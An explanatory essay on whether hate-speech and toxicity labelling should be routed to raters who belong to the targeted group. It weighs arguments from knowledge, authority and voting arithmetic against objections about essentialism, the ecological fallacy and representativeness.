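# Matching annotators to tasks by shared identity: the case for and against

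## How labelling work is assigned, and what routing by identity changes

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching judgements to text, images and other material so that a machine-learning system can learn to make the same judgements. The people who do it are called raters or, in many papers, annotators. They mostly work through crowdsourcing platforms or specialist vendors, often for a fee per item, and the same rater may mark faces in photographs one day and insults in news comments the next. Platforms assign each item to the next qualified rater and seldom take that person's identity into account.

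Identity routing sends material about a social group to raters who belong to that group, so that gay raters judge a comment about gay people and Muslim raters judge a comment about Muslims. The idea mainly concerns hate speech and "toxic" language, where people disagree about the right label. The group that an item is about or attacks is its target group. A rater who identifies as a member of that group is an in-group rater, and anyone else is an out-group rater. Supporters expect in-group raters to notice what others miss. Critics object that the practice reduces people to a category, and some researchers prefer panels that mix in-group and out-group raters.

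### From a comment to a classifier

In *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Bhandari (2023) breaks the making of a hate speech dataset into seven decisions: how to define hate, where to find the text, which labels to offer, what instructions to write, how to run the labelling, whom to recruit and how to combine the answers. The labels can be a plain yes or no, a set of categories such as abusive, hateful, normal and spam, or a scale. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) gave raters four options: very toxic (−2), toxic (−1), unsure (0) and not toxic (1). Their instructions defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably drive people out of a discussion.

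Because people differ, several raters see each item. If three out of five raters call a comment toxic, a majority vote gives it the gold label "toxic", which everyone downstream treats as correct, and the two dissenting votes disappear. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Whose Ground Truth?*, describe this as common practice and warn that it can shut out the views of minority raters. Some systems keep more of the voting information. Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, trained on the share of votes, so a text that three raters in ten found toxic had a training score of 0.3. That score preserves the split but not who voted which way.

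Developers then train a classifier on many thousands of these pairs of text and label, until its outputs come close to the labels, and use it to score comments that no rater has read. They usually test it on labelled items that they held back from training. If the raters misread a certain kind of comment, the classifier will learn to misread it too, and the test will not reveal the mistake because the same sort of rater labelled the test items.

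Clients and platforms usually judge whether raters are qualified by their performance. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, describes a practice that treats raters as interchangeable and picks them for past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with other raters. It uses the term "allocation gap" for the resulting mismatch between raters and the material they label. Selecting for low disagreement can disadvantage minority raters in particular, because a rater who alone recognises an insult looks just like a careless one. Ignoring identity does not produce a neutral crowd either. According to *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), women make up over 60% of crowd raters in the United States, while men are the majority in most of the world.

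Screening questions add another filter. Some cover the rater's age, country, language and, where a client wants it, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The platform generally has only the rater's word for these answers. Other questions form a test with set correct answers. An outside vendor working for Goyal and colleagues recruited English-speaking Americans aged 18 to 35, gave them 50 test questions, required 75% accuracy, and sorted the best scorers by self-described identity into specialised rater pools. The researchers kept ambiguous comments about the groups under study out of the test, because marking one answer as correct would have decided in advance what they wanted to find out.

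In newer pipelines, a language model often proposes the label and the rater confirms or corrects it, so routing by identity can decide only who checks the label. Munir and colleagues report that raters tend to confirm a plausible suggestion.

### Why the question arose

Interest in who labels toxic language grew after 2019, when researchers showed that classifiers made more mistakes on the speech of some minorities. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets. Among tweets the dataset labelled harmless, one classifier flagged as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The team also tested Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool, which gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of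 the dialect understand both as innocuous. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

In the other well-known case, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran the tweets of prominent drag queens through Perspective for *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*. Harmless tweets could score as more toxic than those of known white supremacists. Leiden University's *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020) explains that drag queens may call each other "bitch" as an endearment, and software that relies on the word alone classifies it as abuse.

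These are historical results about particular systems. The classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained were small neural networks whose design predates chatbots. Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, changed repeatedly after the tests. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers or change logs. When another team re-scored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. The service will close in a matter of weeks, on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Among the alternatives, the open-source Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's own public datasets, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which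 are language models for screening content, take their definition of harm from a written prompt, so what they flag depends heavily on who writes it.

The 2019 findings leave open whether the wrong people did the labelling. Jigsaw never documented who its raters were, so, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, outsiders could measure the bias in Perspective but could not trace it to the raters, their instructions or the choice of text. Sap and colleagues also found a remedy that did not require replacing raters. When they told raters that a tweet was probably in African American English, the average rating for "could be seen as offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three quarters of those raters were White. Part of the problem was therefore what raters knew about the author, which a platform can change without asking anyone about their identity.

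### One comment, routed by identity

A commenter on a local news story might write, "Gay couples already have the parade, and now they want the library too." To route this comment by identity, a platform must work out whom it is about, find raters who share that identity, assign the comment to them and combine their answers. Goyal and colleagues set up most of this process for an experiment in which three rater pools labelled the same 25,500 news comments, and their account shows where each step can fail.

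Goyal and colleagues identified the target by combining identity labels already in the dataset with models that detect mentions of a group. The library comment is easy to catch because it contains the word "gay". If the writer had instead put "They already have the parade", the comment would have gone to random raters because it names no group, even though every reader in town would have known whom it meant. Detection can also pick up comments that mention a group without attacking it, such as a gay man's description of his own wedding. Goyal and colleagues concede that their method mixes discussion within a community with remarks about it. Some comments also have several targets. An insult to Black lesbians might go to Black raters, to lesbian raters, or to the much smaller number of people who are both.

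The platform next checks what raters have declared about themselves. These declarations may be years out of date, or false, since a rater who hears that a certain answer brings more work has a reason to give it. The choice of category can also cause problems, even when raters answer honestly. Goyal and colleagues recruited "African American" rather than "Black" raters because they wanted people likely to speak African American English, and the two terms cover different populations. Raters who were both African American and LGBTQ were placed in only one pool. The researchers asked the vendor to cap these raters' share of each pool at 1.5 times the national share, which meant at most 20.1% African Americans in the LGBTQ pool and 6.75% LGBTQ people in the African American pool. The vendor kept the identity records, which privacy law may treat as sensitive, and passed on pseudonymised labels.

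Under random assignment and majority vote, a small group almost never decides a label about itself. The population shares behind those caps were 4.5% for LGBTQ people and 13.4% for African Americans. If a platform's raters mirrored them, five raters drawn at random would include no LGBTQ person 79% of the time and no African American 49% of the time. African Americans would hold a majority of the five places in about 2% of draws, and LGBTQ people in fewer than one in a thousand. Routing by identity lets group members decide these labels, but every rating must then come from a small part of the workforce. When too few members of the group are available, the platform has to wait, settle for fewer ratings or keep going back to the same people.

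Goyal and colleagues collected five ratings per comment from each pool, and five people are a poor sample of any group. Suppose that 60% of LGBTQ raters would call the library comment toxic. Most of a random five would still rate it "not toxic" about 32 times in 100. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. They cite a later study by Sap's team that recruited 641 raters but could show them only 15 posts. A gold label from a routed panel records what a handful of members thought, so it would be a mistake to present it as the community's view.

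Routing also comes in different strengths. At its strictest, only in-group raters label the item, and no one else's view enters the gold label.

A milder version of routing by identity reserves a fixed share of the places for in-group raters, say two in five. How much influence those two raters have depends on how the answers are combined. In a majority vote, the three out-group raters can still override them, whereas every rating affects an average. If the dataset stores each rater's answer, whoever uses it later decides how to combine them.

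The mildest version keeps ordinary assignment and sends selected items to in-group raters for a second reading. This is cheap, but its usefulness depends on which items are selected. If the platform forwards only the items on which its first raters disagreed, it will never forward a coded insult that they all thought was innocent. Forwarding every item that mentions the group would catch more of these insults but cost more. The platform must also decide in advance whose reading stands when the two conflict.

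### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

How much the choice of rater matters depends on the instructions. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks raters for their own judgement, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a written rule. Disagreement in descriptive annotation may reflect a real difference in belief, though it can also be a slip, while disagreement in prescriptive annotation shows that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap.

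The team randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Raters asked for their personal view agreed 74% of the time on average, while those given detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.20 for the first group and 0.78 for the second. The control group, which received only a short definition of hate speech, did no better than the opinion group, with 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.15. Dataset creators who give raters little more than a definition are therefore probably collecting opinions, even if they don't intend to.

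Bhandari concludes that a project that wants opinions may need in-group raters or a deliberately varied pool, whereas one with a precise codebook can use anybody. Denton and colleagues also accept that a developer may want raters to set their own experience aside when the labels have to follow a platform's policy. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse pool even for prescriptive work, because no rulebook covers every case, raters fill the gaps with their own judgement, and implicit biases can survive explicit guidance. They add that somebody has to choose which belief the rule encodes, and that the choice may ignore minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. A content policy can therefore leave the dispute over who should judge unresolved and shift it from the raters to the people who write the policy.

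*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which written guideline they based each label on. Researchers could then see whether in-group and out-group raters apply different guidelines or interpret the same one differently.

### Measuring agreement

Another common measure of agreement among raters is Krippendorff's alpha. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that the raters actually show and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance had distributed the same labels over the items. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case with ten items and two raters, Meg and Owen. Let 1 stand for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic". Meg gives a 1 to two of the items and Owen to four, but only one item gets a 1 from both. Five items get a 0 from both.

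Meg and Owen differ on four of ten items, so Dₒ is 0.40. Together they gave fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two labels drawn at random from those twenty differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442, which is Dₑ. Alpha is then 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.095. Alpha is low even though they agree on six of the ten items, because with so many 0s, chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement.

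Zhao (2026), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement III*, a lecture at Brandeis University, gives the usual reading of alpha, in which a value above 0.8 is reliable, one above 0.67 is acceptable, and a negative one means that raters disagree more than chance would predict. Zhao also notes that alpha treats raters as interchangeable, which advocates of routing deny they are. For example, two in-group and two out-group raters might label four comments. Both in-group raters mark the first two comments as toxic, and both out-group raters mark only the first. Within each pair alpha is 1. For all four raters together, Dₒ is 1/6, Dₑ is 1/2, and alpha drops to 0.67. Someone who saw only the combined figure might suspect careless raters or a vague rule, although all the disagreement is between the two groups and concerns a single comment.

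## The case for letting the targeted group judge

Supporters of identity routing would let in-group raters decide whether the second comment in the example above is toxic. They give three reasons: in-group raters know more about the material, have a right to decide because they bear the harm, and would be outvoted in a random pool. Writers on the subject often treat these reasons as one, but an objection that defeats one can fail against the others, and the reasons do not all support choosing the same raters.

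Some dataset builders already let the targeted group judge. For *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online abuse against women in Africa and the Levant, the researchers recruited only raters who identify as women. They reasoned that such abuse overwhelmingly targets women and girls, and that majority voting can hide the views of the people under attack. The raters also had to be native speakers from the regions concerned and either belong to local civil society groups or work for them as consultants.

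### Lived experience as knowledge

A hospital that needs labels for its scans will ask a doctor. Díaz and colleagues treat lived experience as a similar kind of expertise. They point out that women experience more sexual harassment online than men do and that, among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely to identify it as abuse. Someone who has often seen the same insult in different forms should need fewer clues to recognize it.

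If this is right, out-group raters will make two kinds of mistake. One is missed harm, where they find a comment benign but in-group raters find it toxic. Most readers might take the comment about gay couples who "want the library too" as a complaint about room bookings, while a gay reader who has followed campaigns against library books with gay characters recognises the theme. The other is amplified harm, where out-group raters see toxicity in a comment that in-group raters find benign, as when a drag queen greets a friend as "bitch". Goyal and colleagues had both mistakes in mind when they proposed that the likely targets of abuse are best equipped to label it and should therefore determine the ground truth for toxicity models.

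They also described identity as "a proxy for expertise". Activists and trained experts are scarce and expensive, but several platforms can supply raters with a given identity. On this view, knowledge qualifies a gay rater to judge, and identity is only a sign of that knowledge that a platform can check cheaply.

Bhandari describes a study that compared outside raters' labels for posts with labels from the people who wrote them. The outside raters labeled more conservatively and were less likely to notice implicit references to bullying. But this is better evidence that personal context helps raters than that shared identity does, because the writer of a post knows who said what to whom, and other members of the writer's social group usually do not.

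In a newer study, *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) collected 2,400 AI-generated images from prompts that blind people, people with low vision and people with dwarfism had written about everyday life. Leading toxicity detectors classified every image as safe, but disability experts found harmful representations in 32.2% of the images for the blind and low-vision community and 37.5% of those for people with dwarfism. Some of the harmful images showed blind people going about their day in blindfolds, and others showed adults with dwarfism as children or fantasy characters. The study compared the experts with software, so it doesn't show whether other human raters would have noticed these harms. The experts were researchers who had long been engaged with each community, and the team relied on them partly so that community members wouldn't have to look at offensive images.

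### Standpoint theory and its condition

The philosophical backing for the argument from knowledge comes largely from standpoint theory, a school of feminist epistemology. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, apply it to data labelling and set out its three main claims:

- **Situated knowledge:** what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation. These shape the concepts and habits of attention with which people interpret their experiences, as well as the experiences themselves.
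- **Achievement:** a standpoint is a set of such resources that people develop together, through critical reflection on an oppressive arrangement and resistance to it.
- **Epistemic advantage:** people who occupy the standpoint of a marginalised group often have better access to knowledge about certain subjects, especially the workings of that oppression.

Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of a Black woman in the United States who recognises "Strong Black Woman" as a harmful stereotype where others hear a compliment. She has a concept for what is wrong with the phrase, and they argue that groups develop such concepts through shared reflection.

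The claim that a standpoint must be achieved is a problem for simple forms of identity routing. Someone may suffer discrimination for years without the chance to analyse it with others, and an outsider can acquire the standpoint by joining the group's inquiry and resistance. Fazelpour and Fleisher apply this to hate speech. If the raters with the relevant standpoint are in a minority, majority voting discards the judgement of the people best placed to recognise harm. Adding raters from the same demographic will not help if they have had no chance to develop the standpoint, and the dataset's builders may then wrongly believe they have included that perspective. Fazelpour and Fleisher prefer partnerships with community leaders and advocacy groups.

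A reader who doubts standpoint theory can still accept a weaker form of the argument. Fazelpour and Fleisher note that feminist empiricists attribute much of the same advantage to differences in evidence. For example, people whom strangers often insult have seen more insults.

*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) supports the condition that a standpoint is not automatic. In its experiment, 104 raters judged ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender, chosen because someone with direct experience would plausibly read them differently. Half of the raters had passed a screen for such experience, based on migration status, minority religion, or gender and sexual orientation. They found the posts more relevant to themselves than the other raters did (3.38 against 2.97 on a five-point scale), but their harm ratings did not differ significantly. Raters who had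 a short conversation with a language model about their own experience before labelling gave an average harm rating of 3.12, against 2.78 for those who did not. The researchers acknowledge that the conversation may have hinted at the answer they hoped for, and the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect of screening. Still, these posts should have favoured raters with direct experience, and screening alone showed no clear advantage.

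### Mistakes or matters of taste

Röttger and colleagues accept that raters who give their own judgement may disagree because their beliefs differ. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that this is the wrong way to treat hate speech. They distinguish offence, a feeling that only the person who has it can report, from "isms" such as sexism and racism. An ism is a prejudice or stereotype that exists in a culture whether or not a particular reader minds it. On this account, "Women need to be protected" is sexist even if nobody who hears it is offended, because it draws on a shared stereotype of women as inferior.

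It follows that a rater who overlooks the stereotype has made a mistake, just as a rater who knows no Polish would with Polish comments. Cercas Curry and colleagues attribute such mistakes to missing experience and doubt that even careful guidelines can make up for it. They want researchers to recruit people with the relevant background and, where that is impossible, to let raters mark the items they lack the experience to judge. When a minority with the experience disagrees with a majority without it, the two answers should not count equally.

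This bolder version of the argument requires a fact about each comment that raters get right or wrong. Its supporters must establish that fact without assuming that in-group raters are right, because if in-group labels define the correct answer, out-group raters who disagree are incompetent by definition. Cercas Curry and colleagues appeal to stereotypes circulating in a society, which researchers can observe and catalogue. That should work better for old and familiar stereotypes than for new or local ones. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to know which characteristics would equip a rater to recognise every instance. They are also stricter than Fazelpour and Fleisher about who can learn. In their reading of standpoint theory, raters are largely competent only within their own lived experience, whatever their training.

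### Activists and community experts

*Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compared labels that feminist and anti-racist activists gave to tweets with those from amateurs recruited without any selection criteria. The amateurs labelled more of the tweets as racist or sexist, and Goyal and colleagues count the excess as mislabelling. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, reports that the difference appeared even though both groups had received training.

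Activists' judgments can also be biased. Goyal and colleagues cite a finding by Davidson's team that a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in language typical of Black users as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets in language typical of White users. They also object that Waseem put feminists and anti-racists into one group, which hides any differences between the two.

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), Patton, Blandfort and colleagues studied posts by young people in Chicago with gang ties, as part of a project to detect pathways to violence. Two local experts and two social work students labelled 1,851 tweets containing images, marking aggression, loss and substance use. The experts were a young man from the community and a woman who did outreach work there, whom a violence prevention organisation had picked for their knowledge of local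 language and gang activity. The students learned about the area's history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing twenty of the Twitter users and practised on 100 posts.

The two groups largely agreed about loss and substance use, but the experts labelled 13.4% and 20.3% of the tweets as aggression, and the students only 2.9% and 4.8%. In about 95% of the disagreements over aggression, the experts saw it and the students did not. Interviews with the experts explained part of the gap. The experts could tell "throwing up" a gang sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" one, which shows disrespect. In other pictures, one expert recognised a handmade card as the sort people send from prison and labelled the photo as loss, and both recognised the faces in a drawing as murdered local rappers.

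These examples are especially persuasive because people outside the community could in principle check them. Whether the card came from a prison is a matter of fact, so we can see that outsiders could miss it without assuming that insiders are right. Hiring more outsiders would probably not have helped. The presence of a hand gesture did not make either student significantly more likely to choose "aggression", so Patton and colleagues doubt that more raters without local knowledge would have revealed how much gestures mattered.

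Four people are a very small sample, and the experts admitted that they sometimes chose the wrong label by accident. The groups also differed in preparation. The students had learned to consider alternative readings of each post, while the researchers deliberately gave the experts no definitions of the three labels.

Neither study selected its experienced raters by demographic category alone. Waseem chose people for their activism. In Chicago both local experts were African American, but so was one of the two students, and neither student labelled more than 4.8% of the tweets as aggression. Sharing a race with the young people in the pictures did not close the gap in her case. Some later projects combine identity with experience. *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025) used raters who were trans or non-binary and had experience of trans activism, although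 one person labelled all 300 videos and a second checked only 50.

### The right to decide

Patton and colleagues suggest another explanation for the gap over aggression. Overlooking a threat is a minor inconvenience for a student, but for the local experts it could mean the death of someone they know. All four raters may therefore sometimes have seen the same thing in a picture but set different thresholds for calling it aggressive. Knowing more about gang signs does not settle the right threshold, because that depends on whether a missed threat or a false alarm is worse, and for whom. According to the argument from authority, the people who bear the harm should set the threshold.

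*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (2022) attributes a version of this position to critical data scholars, who hold that the people harmed have the "epistemic prerogative" to define the harm. They add that the most privileged people are poorly equipped to recognise harm, which D'Ignazio and Klein call the "privilege hazard". Given the history of the n-word, for example, white researchers should not decide whether a use of it is offensive.

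This form of the position still depends on a claim about knowledge, since it disqualifies privileged people partly for perceiving things poorly. The argument from authority doesn't need that premise. Suppose an experiment proved that white raters could perfectly predict Black readers' reactions to the word. They could then do the labelling, but the standard they applied would still belong to Black readers. Similarly, a surgeon usually understands an operation better than the patient does, but the patient still decides whether to have it.

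Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, provide evidence that some people can be more inclined than others to act on harm without perceiving more of it. They analysed the judgements of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Women and Asian respondents perceived no more toxicity than their counterparts, yet they were more likely to want the same comments removed. Better training in spotting insults would not resolve this kind of disagreement, and a platform has to adopt some group's standard.

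A group's authority to judge is a better reason for choosing annotators by identity than its members' knowledge is. A gay teenager who has never met an activist or thought much about stereotypes is still a target of the library comment. But removing a comment also affects the person who wrote it, and Chen and Lee describe moderation as a judgement between targets, speakers and the wider community. Cercas Curry and colleagues would let marginalised communities name the discrimination they face without also deciding whether platforms should remove it for everyone. In-group raters could then have the final say on whether a comment is hateful, but only a share in deciding what happens to it.

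Another difficulty is who may speak for the group. A patient decides for one person, but five paid raters would decide for millions of people who never chose them and who, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* stresses, do not all think alike. A community could also exercise its authority by writing or approving the definition of harm, instead of labelling, and raters of any background could then apply it. Xu and colleagues did part of this when they refined their guidelines with two disability advocacy organisations. Someone who accepts the argument from authority can therefore reject identity routing if the group controls the definition and others can apply it faithfully.

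### Outvoted by a random pool

The only premise of the argument from numbers is that a minority's view should have a reasonable chance of affecting labels about that minority. The argument does not depend on the minority knowing more or having a special right to decide.

Take African Americans again, at 13.4% of a platform's raters, with five raters drawn at random for each comment. Any one rater comes from outside the group with probability 0.866, and the probability of exactly k in-group raters among the five is

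P(k) = C(5, k) × 0.134ᵏ × 0.866⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of five.

| In-group raters among the five | Share of items |
|---|---|
| None | 48.7% |
| One | 37.7% |
| Two | 11.7% |
| Three or more | 1.9% |

For about half of the items, one or two raters belong to the targeted group, but the others can outvote them. This affects the label only if in-group and out-group raters read the comment differently. Suppose that 90% of in-group raters would call a coded insult toxic, but only 30% of out-group raters would. A randomly drawn rater then calls it toxic with probability 0.134 × 0.9 + 0.866 × 0.3, or about 0.38, and a majority of five does so 28% of the time. With five in-group raters, the figure is 99%. Buying more labels, the usual remedy for unreliable ones, makes the problem worse. Most raters in the pool would call the comment harmless, so a larger random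 panel is more likely to label it harmless too. With 25 raters, a majority calls the insult toxic only 11% of the time.

Few datasets make it possible to check how often this happens. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that decide labels by simple majority. More than half of the datasets it covers, 78 in all, give no information about the raters' demographics, and only six give the raters' sexual orientation.

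Chen and Lee used their respondents' recorded judgements to simulate moderation by teams of 20 with varying proportions of each group. For each comment, one randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. Chen and Lee then calculated how much this reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Even teams that mirrored the US population protected Black users less than other racial groups, and lesbian, gay and bisexual users less than everyone else. The researchers also simulated a majority vote of five, which required estimating many judgements that respondents had never made. Under that rule, Black respondents were less protected than White ones until they filled about 60% of the places, and lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents were less protected than others until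 they filled about 70%.

On these figures, a proportionally diverse pool would not be enough, which favours routing or reserving a large share of places for in-group raters. But the simulation covers all kinds of comments, while identity routing applies only to comments about the group. It also measures protection from toxicity, not what users lose when harmless comments are removed. Averaging the ratings would by itself reduce the outvoting, as long as some in-group raters saw each comment.

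## The objection that routing reduces people to a category

Critics of identity routing say that it treats raters as examples of a group rather than as individuals. The complaint usually combines four claims: that routing assumes group membership determines how someone judges, that it infers one person's view from a group average, that it treats the group members on the platform as representative of the rest, and that it forces people into categories defined by others. A project may be open to only one of these criticisms, so each needs its own answer.

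### Does routing assume an essence?

Psychologists use "essentialism" for the intuition that a category has a hidden nature that makes its members what they are. According to *Contextualizing the development of social essentialism*, people who think of a category this way tend to see it as stable, natural, sharply bounded and a good guide to what its members are like. Such thinking feeds stereotyping and prejudice. The overview *childhood essentialism* (2025) stresses that the term describes a bias in people's thinking, not a fact about the world. For example, someone who regards the Indian caste system as natural and unchangeable is essentialising it. The objection to routing therefore concerns the beliefs it relies on or encourages.

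In *What's wrong with essentialism?*, the political theorist Anne Phillips (2010) separates four things people mean by essentialism, all of which can occur in labelling. The first is attributing a trait to everyone in a category, as in "gay people can spot homophobia". The second is attributing the trait to the category itself, as if being gay, rather than years of hearing homophobic remarks, made someone good at spotting them. The third is treating a group as a single actor, which a dataset's builders do if they present five raters' votes as "the LGBTQ view" of a comment. The fourth is policing the category by telling people who lack the expected trait that they don't really belong.

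Phillips finds policing the most clearly wrong of the four, and a platform could do it without noticing. Platforms usually prefer raters who seldom disagree with the rest. In a pool of gay raters, that preference would remove those who see nothing wrong with the comment about gay couples and the library, and the remaining labels would look like a consensus among gay people.

Instructions to raters can mix the different meanings. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind project in which people tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about a given group, and raters from that group judged whether they had succeeded. The instructions explained the matching by lived experience, which appeals to history, not nature. But they also described the raters as "best suited to evaluate dialogues from the perspective of the following groups", as though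 each group had one perspective.

In another study, *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, and to say which parts of their identity had influenced them. Two Black women reacted differently to the skincare text. One objected that it treated skin that isn't white as inferior. The other said that its promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her own skin.

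Defenders of routing reply that they need only a statistical tendency. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) offers a model of what that means. In simplified form, it is

b = u + g + e

where b measures how a particular rater tends to judge, u is the average over all raters, g is the shift that goes with the rater's group, and e is the individual's own departure from the group, which averages zero. Nothing in the equation says where g comes from. It could reflect schooling, news coverage or a lifetime of insults, it could shrink over the years, and it could be zero for some kinds of comment. Even opponents of essentialism can accept this much. *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* (2023), a study of statements meant to rebut essentialist beliefs, suggests matching raters to targeted groups in future work.

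This reply succeeds against the claim that routing is essentialist by its nature. Phillips herself thinks generalising about groups is partly a matter of degree, and she notes that few people object when the police assume a violent criminal is more likely to be a man. She also warns that admitting exceptions does not excuse a bad generalisation. Many supposed group differences are tiny. Phillips cites a review by Janet Hyde in which 78% of the measured gender differences were small or close to zero. The defence therefore depends on how strong the evidence is for g on the kind of comment in question.

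It also doesn't support treating each member of a group as an authority on everything that affects the group. Fazelpour and Fleisher, who defend standpoint theory, say that equating a standpoint with a demographic attribute "incorrectly" essentialises people, because it means expecting every member to understand the causes and consequences of the group's oppression in every domain. For example, a gay man who knows homophobic playground insults well may know nothing about how asylum officers treat gay refugees.

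### From a group average to one person

Even a real group tendency is weak evidence about any one member. Inferring what one person will do from their group's average is the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of White raters, who may on average be more likely to label African American English as toxic, though it does not follow that any particular White rater is more likely to do so.

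Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose a platform asks many raters to judge the same 100 ambiguous comments about gay people. In-group raters flag 55 of them on average, and out-group raters flag 45. In both groups, raters' totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of raters are within 15 comments of their group's average.

With these numbers, a quarter of the in-group raters flag fewer comments than the average out-group rater does. If the platform picks one rater at random from each group, the in-group rater flags more comments only 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A platform that sends a comment to a single gay rater to get extra sensitivity will often not get it.

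But platforms usually collect several ratings, and individual differences partly cancel out in an average. With the same invented numbers:

| Raters drawn from each group | How often the in-group average is higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 25 | 99% |

Orlikowski and colleagues grant that group attributes can help predict individual decisions as base rates, meaning first guesses to revise once something is known about the person. The ecological fallacy is therefore a good objection to treating one in-group rater as an expert, but a weak objection to expecting a routed panel to differ on average from a random one. These averages don't show whether the panel that flags more comments is also right more often.

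Strict routing also excludes many raters who would suit the task. Suppose, using the same numbers, that the platform wants raters who flag more than 55 of the 100 comments. Half of the in-group raters qualify, and a quarter of the out-group raters. If 4.5% of the workforce is LGBTQ, the platform would turn away almost eleven qualified out-group raters for every in-group rater who qualifies. Identity is a reasonable first guess for a platform that knows nothing else about its raters. It is harder to defend once the platform has each rater's earlier labels, which are a better guide to that person than a group average.

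### Who ends up speaking for the group

A large in-group panel may still be a poor sample of the group. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a call with Helen, a freelance journalist who offered him her notes for a story she had abandoned because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. She was imagining people from the kind of poor neighbourhood that lenders used to avoid. Táíwò is Black, but he is a professor and the son of skilled immigrants, and he had not grown up in such a place either. He writes that if he had, the two of them probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

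Táíwò calls this habit deference, which means handing authority to whoever in the room fits the relevant social category, regardless of what that person knows or has lived through. People usually reach influential rooms through advantages that most of their group lacks, so deference leads to "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. The introduction to Jacobin's interview *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) adds his complaints that deference caricatures marginalised people and weakens relationships between people with a common purpose.

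Táíwò was writing about activists and academics, whereas most crowd workers are hardly an elite and decide only on labels. But the selection that worries him also happens on labelling platforms, where a rater needs internet access, the right language, spare hours and a willingness to read insults for money. Goyal and colleagues drew their LGBTQ pool only from people aged 18 to 35. Age can matter, as people interviewed for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* observed that older speakers mostly use "bitch" as an insult, while younger ones are more likely to reclaim it.

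The raters in that study are closer to Táíwò's elites. The researchers recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people in the field, partly because they wanted raters who understood content moderation research. Of the 54 people who signed up, 21 finished the task. The researchers say that these raters do not represent their communities, but anyone who later reuses the labels as "Black" or "LGBTQ" judgements could easily overlook that.

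Random assignment has the same weakness. It draws on the same platform with the same entry tests, and under majority voting most decisions then fall to out-group raters, who are no more representative of the targeted group. Táíwò concedes that deference is often an improvement on what came before, and that the person deferred to may well know more than the others in the room. The reply is therefore a reason to prefer routing to a random pool, but it doesn't justify calling the result the community's verdict.

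The reply also does not address Táíwò's argument that deference gives people an excuse to hand over work that is theirs to do. A company that announces that gay raters approved its labels shifts the blame for a bad label onto people who had no part in writing its policy.

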